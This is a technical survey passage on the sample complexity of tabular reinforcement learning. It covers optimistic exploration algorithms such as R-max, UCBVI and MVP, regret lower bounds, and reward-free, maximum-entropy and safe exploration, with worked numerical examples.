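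Model-free methods save a great deal of memory by learning action values directly, without storing a model. In the example, a table of action values has 10⁷ entries, while the estimated model may have 10¹⁰. But according to Chen and colleagues, many classical model-free methods, including standard Q-learning, do not achieve the optimal rate in some regimes. Variance reduction achieves it for small ε, but Sidford and colleagues' guarantee requires at least 1/(1−γ)³ samples per state-action pair, which is 100 times the minimum for the plug-in method when γ = 0.9. Chen and colleagues list as an important open question whether any model-free method can be optimal at every sample size and still keep its memory advantage.

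## Learning while acting by planning in an optimistic model

Without a simulator, an agent can sample transitions only in states that its own actions lead to. The simplest way to adapt the plug-in method is to re-estimate the model after every episode, plan in it as if it were true, and follow the resulting policy. This can fail permanently, as the two-state example with three steps shows. Climbing at the first step is worth 1.4 and resting is worth 1.2. Suppose the agent has tried each action once at that step and the climb failed. The estimated chance of success is then zero, so climbing has a planned value of only 0.8. The agent therefore rests at the first step of every later episode and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. This happens with probability one half and lowers the expected return by 0.2 in each of those episodes.

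Occasional random actions would fix this example, but in other environments they take exponentially long. If an agent has to pick the one right action out of ten at each of ten steps, and any mistake sends it back to the start, random play succeeds on average once in ten billion episodes. An efficient agent must deliberately seek out states where it lacks data, and finding a route to them is a planning problem. Theorists therefore use the planner for exploration too, by altering the model or reward they give it.

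The numerical example below has 1,000 states, 10 actions and H = 10, and counts omit constants and logarithms unless noted.

### Known and unknown states

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there m times. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it plans in a reduced model that keeps the known states, with their estimated transitions, and merges all the others into one absorbing state. The planner solves this model twice:

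- For exploitation, the known states pay their usual rewards and the absorbing state pays nothing. The solution is the best policy that relies only on known states.
- For exploration, only the absorbing state pays. The solution is the policy most likely to escape from the known states.

The agent exploits if the exploitation policy is nearly optimal, and otherwise explores. (In its simplest form, this test requires knowing the optimal value.)

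One of the two policies is always useful. Let p be the probability that the optimal policy leaves the known states during an episode. The reward after leaving is at most H, so ignoring it lowers the optimal policy's value by at most pH. If every policy that relies on known states is more than ε short of optimal, then p must exceed ε/H, and the planner can find a policy that leaves the known states with at least that probability. Each time it does, it collects one of the limited number of samples still missing.

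R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one planning problem. In its model, every state-action pair with fewer than m samples leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward at every remaining step. The agent follows the planner's policy without having to determine whether it will explore or exploit. If the policy is likely to reach an under-sampled pair, the agent collects data. Otherwise, the policy's high value in the model comes from known pairs, so it also does well in the real environment.

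This argument is simple but wasteful. By the simulation lemma, m must be about SH⁴/ε² for the model to be accurate. With a separate transition table for each step, each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step needs m samples, and each new sample may take H/ε episodes. The total is S²AH⁶/ε³ episodes, which is 10¹³ in the example with ε = 1, compared with 10⁷ at the minimax rate of SAH³/ε². Much of the waste comes from the threshold, because R-max does not use a pair's data until it has m samples, and m is large enough to estimate the entire row accurately.

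### Three ways to plan under uncertainty

Later algorithms drop the threshold and let uncertainty shrink gradually. They differ in what they require of the planner.

UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, keeps a confidence set of all models consistent with the data so far. It then searches this set for the model with the highest optimal value and finds that model's optimal policy. An ordinary planning oracle cannot do this search because it takes a single model as input, but a modified value iteration can do it in a small finite MDP. Before each update, it moves as much probability as the confidence set allows from the worst next states to the best one. This works because the set constrains each state-action pair separately. For richer classes of models, the joint search can be much harder than planning. UCRL2 also has a weaker regret guarantee because it requires accurate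 rows of transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues put its guarantee for episodes above the minimax rate by a factor of at least √(H²S), or about 316 in the example.

UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) plans in a single estimated model and adds an exploration bonus to the reward wherever data are scarce. Azar, Osband and Munos introduced it in 2017.

Posterior sampling also plans in one model, but draws it at random. The agent starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each episode, it draws a model from the posterior and follows that model's optimal policy. The method works with any ordinary planner and needs no reward bonus, which is one reason it recurs in work on factored processes. In the two-state example, climbing at the first step is the better choice whenever its chance of success exceeds one third. With a uniform prior, an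 agent whose only climb failed still has a 4/9 chance of drawing a model in which climbing is better, so it soon climbs again. After ten failures in a row, that chance is about 1%.

Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved a regret bound for posterior sampling in 2013. Given the data, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret is therefore the average gap between the value of the agent's policy in the sampled model and its value in the real environment. The agent runs this policy, so it collects data where the gap arises. The bound holds on average over the prior, so it gives a weaker guarantee for any particular MDP than the worst-case bounds for UCBVI.

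### UCBVI step by step

Chen and colleagues present a version of UCBVI with a simpler bonus than the original. Each episode has four stages:

1. For every state s, action a and step h, the agent counts its visits, N_h(s, a), and how many of them led to each next state s′.
2. It divides the counts to get the estimated transition probabilities P̂_h(s′ | s, a).
3. It works backwards from the last step, starting with V_{H+1} = 0, and computes

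   Q_h(s, a) = min { r_h(s, a) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s, a), H },

   with V_h(s) the largest Q_h(s, a) over the actions. Where there are no visits yet, Q_h(s, a) = H.
4. It plays one episode, always taking the action with the largest Q_h.

The bonus is

b_h(s, a) = c₁ √(σ̂² L / N_h(s, a)) + c₂ H L / N_h(s, a),

where σ̂² is the variance of V_{h+1} over next states under P̂_h(· | s, a), L is a logarithmic factor, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. This is the error that Bernstein's inequality allows in an average of N_h(s, a) samples. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bonus of about H√(L/N), which depends only on the count.

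The difference is large even in the two-state example. Resting always has the same outcome, so its variance is zero and its bonus after n tries is 3/n, if we set the constants and L to 1 and treat the values at step two as known. After about 15 tries, the bonus falls below 0.2, the amount by which climbing is better, and the agent stops resting at the first step. With the Hoeffding bonus, 3/√n, this could take 225 tries.

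With the variance bonus, UCBVI requires slightly more than an ordinary planning oracle, because the bonus at step h depends on V_{h+1}, which becomes available only during the backward pass. The agent therefore has to compute bonuses inside the planner. It can instead add a Hoeffding bonus to the reward before planning, and then, apart from the cap at H, it can use any planner, but the regret is larger by a factor of √H. With the Hoeffding bonus, a planner with error ε_opt adds at most ε_opt to each episode's shortfall, whereas the plug-in theorem multiplies the error by the horizon.

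### Why the computed values are optimistic

With high probability, Q_h is never below the true optimal value Q⋆_h. The proof is by backward induction on h. At the end of the episode, both values are zero. In outline, if V_{h+1} is at least V⋆_{h+1} in every state, then replacing V_{h+1} by V⋆_{h+1} in the formula for Q_h can only lower the result. The new expression differs from Q⋆_h by the bonus plus the estimation error (P̂_h − P_h)V⋆_{h+1}. Since V⋆_{h+1} is a fixed function, Bernstein's inequality bounds this error directly, and the bonus is large enough to cover it. The cap preserves the inequality because no true value exceeds H.

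In the replacement step, raising the values of the next states can make them more alike, which lowers the variance and hence the bonus. Choosing c₂ ≥ c₁² ensures that the increase in the average outweighs the decrease in the bonus.

### From bonuses to regret

Optimism means that the computed value V is at least the unknown V⋆, so the shortfall V⋆ − V^π of the agent's policy π is at most V − V^π. Both V and V^π are values for the actions π chooses, so subtracting their Bellman equations step by step shows that V − V^π is the expected sum, along the agent's path, of the bonuses and the model errors (P̂_h − P_h)V_{h+1}. An episode with a large shortfall must therefore pass through state-action pairs with large bonuses or model errors, and each visit adds data there.

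Chen and colleagues give a short calculation for the total of the bonuses. Ignoring the smaller second term, each bonus is about σ/√N, where σ² is the variance of the next state's value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over all steps of all K episodes is at most

√(sum of 1/N) × √(sum of σ²).

For one state, action and step, successive visits contribute 1, then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which adds up to about log K. There are SAH such combinations, so the first sum is at most about SAH, up to the logarithm. The second sum uses the variance argument from the simulator setting. Along one episode, the expected one-step variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². Over K episodes this gives KH². The product is

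√(SAH × KH²) = √(SAH³K).

Bounding each variance separately by H² would give H³ per episode, and regret of √(SAH⁴K).

The model errors are harder to control because P̂_h and V_{h+1} come from the same history. The usual proof for UCBVI compares V_{h+1} with the fixed function V⋆_{h+1}. The difference between the two depends on the data, and covering every function it might be brings back a factor of S. The resulting regret bound is

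√(SAH³K) + S²AH³.

The second, lower-order term does not grow with K, but it stays larger than the first until K reaches S³AH³. This number of episodes is called the burn-in, and it is larger than the lower-order term. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) distinguishes the two for problems without episodes. In the example, the lower-order term is 10¹⁰ and the burn-in is 10¹³ episodes. By then the theorem guarantees an average shortfall of at most about 1/S, or 0.001, per episode, so its bound is optimal only when the target shortfall is about that small or smaller.

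### The lower bound

Domingues and colleagues (2021) gave a detailed proof that every algorithm has regret of order at least √(SAH³K) on some MDP, once K is at least SAH. Jin and colleagues had sketched a proof in 2018. In the 2021 construction, the agent chooses how long to wait at the start, up to a fixed fraction of the episode. It then moves down a tree to one of the leaves and takes an action. This leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step in the last part of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives none. The probability of reaching the good state is ½, except for one hidden combination of time, leaf and action, for which it is ½ + α.

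There are about SAH combinations, and the agent can test only one per episode. Telling a coin with bias ½ + α from a fair one takes about 1/α² flips, so finding the right combination takes about SAH/α² episodes. Until then, the agent loses about αH per episode. Setting α to √(SAH/K) keeps the combination hidden for most of the K episodes, and the total loss is then about

K × αH = √(SAH³K).

The same construction gives a lower bound on sample complexity. A shortfall of ε corresponds to α = ε/H, so the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes.

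Chen and colleagues prove the regret bound differently, by combining S/2 separate versions of the two-state survival problem used to prove the simulator lower bound. Every action carries a risk of about 1/H, and at each step a different hidden action may be slightly safer. Their bound is the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, and it holds for every K. HK is the most an agent could lose, and it is the smaller of the two only when K is below SAH.

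### Removing the burn-in

Between 2017 and 2021, new algorithms reduced the burn-in to the smaller of SAH⁵ and S³AH episodes. That is 10⁹ in the example, still a long way above SAH = 10⁵, where the lower bound stops being trivial. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap. They proved that a modified version of MVP ("monotonic value propagation"), an optimistic algorithm much like UCBVI, has regret of at most

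min { √(SAH³K), HK }

up to logarithms, for every K. The result assumes only that an episode's total reward is at most H.

The new proof bounds the model errors without comparing V_{h+1} to V⋆_{h+1}. P̂_h and V_{h+1} use samples from different steps, which makes them independent when the agent has a simulator and a fixed horizon. Online, they are dependent because the history determines how often and when the agent visits each state-action pair. If the visit counts were fixed in advance, P̂_h and V_{h+1} would be independent again, and one could prove the bound for each possible record of counts and combine the results with a union bound. For UCBVI, the number of possible records grows exponentially with K, which makes the union bound useless.

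MVP has far fewer possible records because it updates its model rarely. It recomputes the estimate for a state, action and step only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, which happens about log₂K times at most. The modified version also uses only the latest batch of samples, roughly the second half, and discards the older ones. Zhang and colleagues define a "profile", which lists the batch in use for every state, action and step in every episode. The proof then has three steps:

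1. Imagine that K next states for every state, action and step are drawn before learning starts, and that the agent receives them in order as it makes its visits. This changes nothing about the agent's experience, but now each batch is a fixed set of independent samples.
2. Fix a profile. The values V_{h+1} then depend only on batches from later steps, so they are independent of P̂_h, and a standard concentration inequality bounds the total model error.
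3. Take a union bound over all profiles. There are at most (4SAHK)^(SAH log₂K + 1) of them, so the logarithm of their number is about SAH, up to logarithmic factors.

That logarithm is linear in S, whereas the older argument had S². The sum of the model errors is then at most on the order of the sum of the bonuses. Updating infrequently also reduces the number of calls to the planner.

"No burn-in" refers to the powers of S, A and H, but the theorem is still weak at realistic sample sizes. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.01, the first expression takes about 10¹⁷ episodes to drop below the trivial bound HK in the example. Chen and colleagues point out that UCBVI's burn-in could be an artefact of the analysis, because nobody has proved a lower bound for UCBVI specifically. They also list as an open question whether any algorithm can avoid a burn-in when the transitions are the same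 at every step, or when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon.

MVP performs better on easy problems and doesn't need their difficulty as an input. Zhang and colleagues prove a second regret bound of √(SAHK × var) + SAH², where var measures how random the environment is and is at most of order H². In a deterministic environment, var is zero and the regret levels off at about SAH², or 10⁶ in the example, ignoring logarithmic factors.

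### From regret to a near-optimal policy

The usual conversion from regret shows that MVP needs SAH³/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy. This matches the lower bound, and the guarantee holds for every ε up to H because MVP has no burn-in.

The conversion picks one of the played policies at random. This policy is good on average, but the guarantee is weak at high confidence because Markov's inequality bounds the shortfall only by 1/δ times the average. For 99% confidence, this would multiply the number of episodes by 10,000. Picking several policies and testing them takes far fewer episodes. Each pick has at least an even chance of a shortfall of at most twice the average, so seven picks almost always include a good one. Testing a policy to within ε takes about H²/ε² episodes, or 100 in the example, compared with 10⁷ for learning.

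Counted in single transitions, the rate is SAH⁴/ε², the same as with a simulator, even though the agent has to travel to each state and can't sample states directly. The rates match because a state that every policy reaches with probability at most q affects the value of an episode by at most qH, so the agent doesn't need to know much about states that are hard to reach. Correspondingly, the online guarantee covers only the value from the starting state, while the simulator results cover every state.

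### Whether model-free methods reach the same rate

Model-free methods use neither a model nor a planner. Q-UCB, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps one optimistic value for each state, action and step. After each transition, it moves the value for the pair just visited towards the sum of the reward, the next state's value and a bonus. On the n-th visit, the new observation gets a weight of (H+1)/(H+n). With these weights, an error at one step has a total influence of 1 + 1/H on later updates, which compounds over H steps to a factor of at most e. However, weights this large make the method rely mainly on the most recent n/H or so samples. Its regret is √(SAH⁵K), a factor of H above the minimax rate. A variance-based bonus lowers this to √(SAH⁴K) when K is large.

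Variance reduction, which Sidford and colleagues had used with a simulator, removes the remaining factor. UCB-Advantage (2020) reached the optimal rate this way, but only after a burn-in of S⁶A⁴H²⁷ episodes. Li, Shi and colleagues cut this to SAH⁹ in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, tracks both upper and lower confidence bounds and fixes its reference value function early, once the two bounds are close. A related method, UCB-M-Q, has a burn-in of only SAH⁵, but it needs as much memory as storing a model would.

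| Algorithm | Burn-in, in episodes | Burn-in in the example | Episodes for ε = 1 in the example | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, 2017 | S³AH³ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | S²AH |
| MVP, 2021 version | S³AH | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | S²AH |
| UCB-M-Q, 2021 | SAH⁵ | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | S²AH |
| MVP, 2023 version | none | none | 10⁷ | S²AH |
| Q-UCB, 2018 | never optimal | never optimal | 10⁹ | SAH |
| UCB-Advantage, 2020 | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 10⁴⁹ | 10²¹ | SAH |
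| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, 2021 | SAH⁹ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | SAH |

For ε = 1, plain Q-UCB has a better guarantee than Q-EarlySettled-Advantage, which becomes better only when ε falls below about 1/H. In the example, memory use falls from up to 10⁸ stored numbers to 10⁵. In their November 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues still list Q-EarlySettled-Advantage as the most sample-efficient model-free method, and MVP as the only online algorithm proved to reach the minimax rate with no burn-in.

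## The first near-optimal algorithm for exploring without a reward

UCBVI and MVP explore to learn a good policy for one reward. The agent stops trying actions that look poor under that reward, so it has little data on states and actions that might be good under a different one. In practice, people often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and an online learner has to collect new episodes for each version. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) proposed collecting the data once, before anyone has chosen a reward, and then using a planner to compute a policy for any reward chosen later.

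### Two phases and a guarantee for every reward

In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function r and has to return a policy π̂ using only the recorded data. With probability at least 1−p, the following must hold for every r:

V⋆(s₁; r) − V^π̂(s₁; r) ≤ ε.

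Jin and colleagues require that, with probability 1−p, the data are good for all rewards at once. The guarantee therefore covers rewards that someone designs after studying the data or the policies computed for earlier rewards. If the data were only required to fail with probability at most p for each reward separately, every dataset could be bad for some reward, and an adversary who inspected the data could choose that reward.

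### States too rare to matter

Some states may be nearly impossible to reach, and then no exploration strategy can estimate their transitions. Jin and colleagues call a state s at step h δ-significant if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. (Here δ is this threshold, and p is the probability of failure.)

Their example has five states. The agent starts in s₀ and chooses between two actions. The other four states are absorbing, so its later actions have no effect. No action leads to s₄. The agent's best chance of reaching s₂ is 10⁻⁶, by taking action a₂. With δ = 10⁻⁵, s₂ and s₄ are insignificant, while s₁ and s₃ are significant. Visiting s₂ a thousand times would take a billion episodes on average. The agent loses almost nothing by ignoring it, because even if s₂ gave the maximum reward at every step, it would add at most 10⁻⁵ to the value of any policy when H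 = 10.

Any policy visits the insignificant states at a given step with total probability at most Sδ. An error there changes the value by at most H, so the total effect over H steps is at most H²Sδ. Setting δ = ε/(2SH²) limits this to ε/2. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, the threshold δ is 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### The algorithm

1. For one state s and step h, the agent sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 everywhere else. The value of a policy is then its probability of reaching s at step h.
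2. It runs an online learner called EULER for N₀ episodes with this reward and keeps all N₀ policies that EULER played. It changes each one to take a uniformly random action in s at step h.
3. It repeats this for all SH combinations of state and step, and pools the policies.
4. It plays N further episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool. Only these episodes form the dataset.
5. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from the counts in the dataset.
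6. Whenever a reward arrives, it gives P̂ and the reward to a planner.

The random action in step 2 is necessary because the artificial reward for reaching s is the same whichever action the agent takes there, so EULER can maximize it without trying every action. Discarding EULER's own episodes simplifies the proof because those episodes depend on one another, while the N final episodes are independent draws from one distribution.

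Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, introduced EULER, an optimistic method similar to UCBVI. It keeps lower as well as upper bounds on the optimal values and uses the gap between them to correct its variance-based bonus. Its regret is smaller when the achievable return is small, which is why Jin and colleagues chose it. Let q be the highest probability with which any policy reaches the target. They show that EULER's policies fall short of q on average by at most about

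√(SAHq/N₀) + S²AH⁴/N₀,

ignoring logarithms. The q under the root comes from the variance of the return. An episode earns either 0 or 1, and such a variable has a variance no larger than its mean.

The q under the root greatly reduces the N₀ needed for rarely reached states. The shortfall must be at most q/2, and the first term is small enough once N₀ is about SAH/q. Without that q, N₀ would have to be about SAH/q². Since q can be as small as ε/(2SH²), the total over all targets would then grow like S⁴/ε², whereas the algorithm needs only S²/ε² when ε is small.

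### What the pool covers

The second term of EULER's bound requires N₀ to be about S²AH⁴/δ. With that many episodes per target, every δ-significant state s at step h satisfies

P^π_h(s, a) ≤ 2SAH × μ_h(s, a) for every action a and every policy π.

Here P^π_h(s, a) is the probability that π reaches s at step h and takes action a there, and μ_h(s, a) is the same probability for a policy drawn from the pool. The factor of 2 appears because EULER's policies reach the target at least half as often as the best policy. The factor A comes from choosing the action at random, and the factor SH comes from dividing the pool among SH targets.

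Such a pool is called a policy cover because its policies together reach every significant state at least a fixed fraction as often as any policy could. In the example, that fraction is 1/200,000. If some policy always reaches a certain state, the pool tries each action there at least once every 200,000 episodes on average. For a state right at the threshold, this could take 40 billion episodes.

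### Why one dataset serves every reward

It is enough to show that, for every policy and every reward, the estimated model's value from the starting state is within ε of the true value. The planner's policy then loses at most 2ε + ε_opt, by the three-part decomposition of a planner's loss.

For a fixed policy and reward, the error in value is the expected sum of the one-step errors (P̂_h − P_h)V̂_{h+1} along the policy's path in the real environment. The proof bounds this sum in three steps:

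1. Insignificant states contribute at most ε/2.
2. At significant states, the average error is at most the square root of the average squared error. The coverage guarantee allows the proof to average over the pool's visits instead of the policy's, which multiplies the squared error by at most 2SAH.
3. Over the pool's visits, the average squared error is at most about H²S/N, for every function of the next state with values between 0 and H.

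The reward affects the one-step errors only through V̂_{h+1}, which is a function of this kind for every reward, so the third step covers all rewards at once.

That step also explains one of the factors of S in the result. For a fixed function and one action per state, the data must determine S averages. The estimated average at a state that receives a share μ of the samples has a squared error of about H²/(μN). Weighting by μ leaves H²/N, and adding over the states gives H²S/N. Extending the bound to all functions adds only a constant factor and logarithmic factors, because a function on S states is specified by S numbers. Bounding each row separately, as in the naive argument for simulators, would allow a different worst function for every state and add another factor of S. The proof can consider one action per state because V̂_{h+1} does not depend on the action at step h, and this saves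 a factor of A.

Over H steps, the total error at significant states is about

H × √(2SAH × H²S/N) ≈ √(H⁵S²A/N),

so N ≈ H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough.

### The bound and its lost powers of H

Adding the SHN₀ episodes that EULER uses gives the full bound,

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε,

up to constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues call the algorithm near-optimal because they also prove that the factor S²A/ε² is unavoidable.

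The second term is of lower order only as ε goes to zero. In the example with ε = 1, the first term is 10¹² episodes and the second is 10²⁰. The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/(S²H²), which is 10⁻⁸ here. Learning a policy for one known reward takes 10⁷ episodes at the minimax rate, so by these bounds reward-free exploration would take fewer episodes than learning each policy separately only if there were more than 10¹³ different rewards. For very small ε, this threshold falls to SH², or 100,000 rewards.

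The first term has a factor of H⁵. Squaring values as large as H contributes H², adding errors over H steps contributes another H², and dividing the pool among H target steps contributes the final H.

Two of these powers of H are avoidable. The proof bounds the error at each step by the full range of values, although by the variance argument the errors can't all be that large. Dividing the pool also wastes data, because the proof counts each policy only toward the step it was trained to reach, even though every episode provides data at all H steps. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise attributes the loose dependence on H to learning about one state at a time. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) drop the separate targets and reach H⁴, and later algorithms reach H³.

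### Two planners

Value iteration solves the estimated model exactly. In the example, this takes at most S²AH = 10⁸ multiplications, or about a hundredth of a second at ten billion multiplications per second. Once the data are collected, each new reward requires only this computation.

Jin and colleagues also analyse natural policy gradient, a method closer to those used in practice. It starts with uniformly random actions. Each update computes the values Q^π of the current policy π in the estimated model, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ^π), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At the last step of the two-state example, resting has a value 0.4 higher than climbing. With η = 1/3, each update multiplies the odds of resting by about 1.14, so they reach 55 to 1 after thirty updates.

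After T updates, the policy's loss in the model is at most

H log A/(ηT) + ηH².

The proof tracks the relative entropy between the policy and an optimal one. It starts at no more than log A per step, and an update reduces it whenever the policy has a large loss. Updates also never lower the policy's value, so the final policy is at least as good as the average one. With the best η, reaching ε_opt takes 4H³ log A/ε_opt² updates. For ε_opt = 1 in the example, this is about 9,200 updates, each requiring a backward pass through the model, whereas value iteration needs only one pass in total. Value iteration is the better choice for a finite model, but the result shows that the exploration data also work with a very different planner.

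### R-max without rewards

R-max needs little change to explore without rewards. Jin and colleagues set the reward to 0 in known states and 1 in unknown ones, so the agent always plans to reach unknown states. When this policy rarely reaches them, no policy reaches them often, and the model of the known states is accurate enough to plan for any reward.

The analysis gives a bound of H¹¹S²A/(ε³p) episodes. The model needs about SH⁸/ε² samples for each action in a known state, and the chance of escape has to fall to about ε/H³. Collecting samples for SA state-action pairs at that rate takes about H¹¹S²A/ε³ episodes, though the algorithm keeps separate counts for each step, which would seem to add another factor of H. The remaining factor of 1/p appears because the agent plans in the model from a randomly chosen episode, which might be one of the few with a high chance of escape.

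The paper calls this sample complexity quite poor, but how it compares with that of the algorithm based on EULER depends on ε. With ε = 1 and p = 0.01 in the example, both bounds are 10²⁰. At ε = 0.001, this bound is 10²⁹, while the bound for the EULER-based algorithm is 10²³.

### Maximum-entropy exploration

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, had already treated exploration without rewards as an optimisation problem. They look for the policy that spreads its time most evenly across states, as measured by the entropy −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s.

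Entropy is not an ordinary reward, because the contribution of a state depends on how often the agent already visits it. Hazan and colleagues nevertheless need only an ordinary planner. They maintain a mixture of policies, from which the agent draws one at the start of each episode, and improve it in rounds:

1. Estimate the state distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Set the reward of each state to the slope of the entropy at d, which is −log d(s) up to a constant.
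3. Ask the planner for a near-optimal policy under this reward, and add it to the mixture with a small weight.

If the mixture spends 90%, 9% and 1% of its time in three states, their rewards are about 0.1, 2.4 and 4.6, so the next policy heads for the rarest state. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, which maximises a concave function by repeatedly maximising a linear approximation to it. Because −log d(s) grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero, Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. About S/ε² calls to the planner, ignoring logarithmic factors, then bring the entropy within ε of its maximum.

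The planner in this method receives a reward but no model, so in an unknown environment it has to learn as well as plan. For finite MDPs, Hazan and colleagues build one from a variant of E3 that keeps its transition counts from one call to the next. The whole method then takes

S²A/((1−γ)²ε³) + S³/ε⁶

episodes. In their 2018 experiments with a pendulum, a car and a simulated four-legged robot, they used reinforcement learning agents with neural networks as planners, without such guarantees.

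To compare this approach with their own, Jin and colleagues calculate how accurate the optimisation must be to provide a policy cover, using the average of log d(s) over all states as a related objective. Suppose another policy visits some state more than 4S times as often as the policy found. Mixing in that other policy with a weight of about 1/S would then raise the objective by about 1/S. Optimising to within about 1/S rules this out, and substituting ε = 1/S into S²A/ε³ shows that the data needed grows as S⁵. They claim only that this much data is sufficient. Their calculation omits the second term of Hazan and colleagues' bound, which would become S⁹ under the same substitution. It also requires every state to be reachable, since an unreachable state, such as s₄ in the five-state example, makes the average of log d(s) minus infinity for every policy.

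*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) gives faster methods for maximising entropy itself. It treats the problem as a game in which a forecaster predicts the agent's next visits from past counts, and the agent receives a larger reward for visits to which the forecaster gave low probability. Each round needs only one episode, because the agent no longer has to estimate the state distribution of every policy accurately. A refined version first builds a model by reward-free exploration and takes about H²SA/ε² episodes when ε is small. This is linear in S, so maximising entropy is statistically easier than preparing for every reward. However, ε here is a shortfall in entropy, so it does not directly measure the loss under a later reward. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) extends the Frank–Wolfe method to several agents exploring at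 once, and still assumes an approximate planning oracle for each agent.

Tiapkin and colleagues also maximise the entropy of the agent's whole path through an episode. A planner can do this by replacing the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation with the logarithm of Σ exp(Q). Because this formula is smooth, the policy's loss is proportional to the square of the error in Q, so the number of episodes grows only as 1/ε. But maximising this entropy does not guarantee that the agent covers the environment well. When transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy chooses actions uniformly at random, which can take exponentially long to reach some states.

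### Exploring under a safety constraint

Reward-free exploration tries every action in every significant state, which may be unacceptable for a car or a mobile network. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a known cost for each state and action. Every policy the agent plays during exploration must have an expected total cost of at most τ per episode. The agent later receives a reward, a new cost function and a new limit, and must plan for them using the data it collected while exploring.

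No agent could meet the limit from the first episode without prior knowledge, so the agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ. It computes an uncertainty U(π), which bounds the error in the estimated value of a policy π under any reward or cost. A policy counts as safe if its estimated cost plus U(π) is at most τ. The agent plays the baseline until the model is accurate enough for the baseline, then repeatedly plays the safe policy with the largest uncertainty. It stops when U(π) is below a threshold T for all safe policies.

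The new constraint may allow policies that were unsafe during exploration, so the model has to be accurate for them too. Huang and colleagues ensure this by constructing U to be concave. If the agent follows an unsafe policy with a small probability and the baseline otherwise, the mixture can still meet the limit, and concavity makes its uncertainty at least that probability times the unsafe policy's uncertainty. A small U for every safe mixture therefore keeps U for every policy to at most 4T/κ in finite MDPs, or 40T when κ = 0.1. The argument works because the limit applies to expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed τ.

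The second phase needs more than an ordinary planning oracle, because the planner has to maximise the new reward among policies whose estimated cost plus U(π) stays below the new limit. Since U is concave, this set of policies need not be convex, which can make the search harder than ordinary planning.

Without constraints, and with each episode's total reward capped at 1, the algorithm needs HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best rate known at the time. Constraints in both phases multiply this by 1/(Δ²Δ_min²), where Δ is the gap between the exploration limit and the lowest achievable cost, and Δ_min is a lower bound on such gaps in both phases. They also add a term of HS²A/(Δ²κ²), which does not depend on ε. The phrase "nearly no additional" in the paper's title holds only if these margins are treated as constants. If Δ and Δ_min are both 0.1, the bound on the number of episodes is at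 least 10,000 times larger.

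## How many episodes it takes to prepare for every reward

For small ε, the 2020 algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes to prepare for every reward. Within months, two new algorithms lowered this to H³S²A/ε², and a proof that no algorithm can do better came in 2026. Both new algorithms give the planner a single artificial reward that measures how uncertain the model is, rather than a separate target for each state, so the agent always heads for the states and actions where its estimates could be most wrong.

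### Planning for the largest possible error

Kaufmann and colleagues call their algorithm RF-UCRL, a reward-free relative of UCRL2. Before each episode it computes a number E_h(s, a) for every state, action and step:

E_h(s, a) = min { H − h, (H − h) √(2β/n_h(s, a)) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) max over b of E_{h+1}(s′, b) },

with E_{H+1} = 0. Here n_h(s, a) counts the visits so far, and β is about S + log(SAH/δ), ignoring a logarithm of the count. The agent plays the policy that maximises E. It stops once E_1 is at most ε/2 for every action in the starting state.

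With high probability, E_h(s, a) is at least as large as the error in the estimated Q-value of any policy under any reward. The total absolute error of the row P̂_h(· | s, a) is at most √(2β/n), and the reward remaining after step h is at most H − h, so their product bounds the effect of that row's error for every reward. The sum over next states adds the errors from later steps, and the maximum over b covers every policy. When the agent stops, each policy's estimated value is off by at most ε/2, so an exact planner returns a policy whose value is within ε of optimal.

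This recursion is a Bellman equation with the bonus in place of the reward. Without the cap at H − h, any planner could solve it with one call per episode. The bonus depends only on visit counts, so the agent can compute it before planning, which is impossible with UCBVI's variance bonus.

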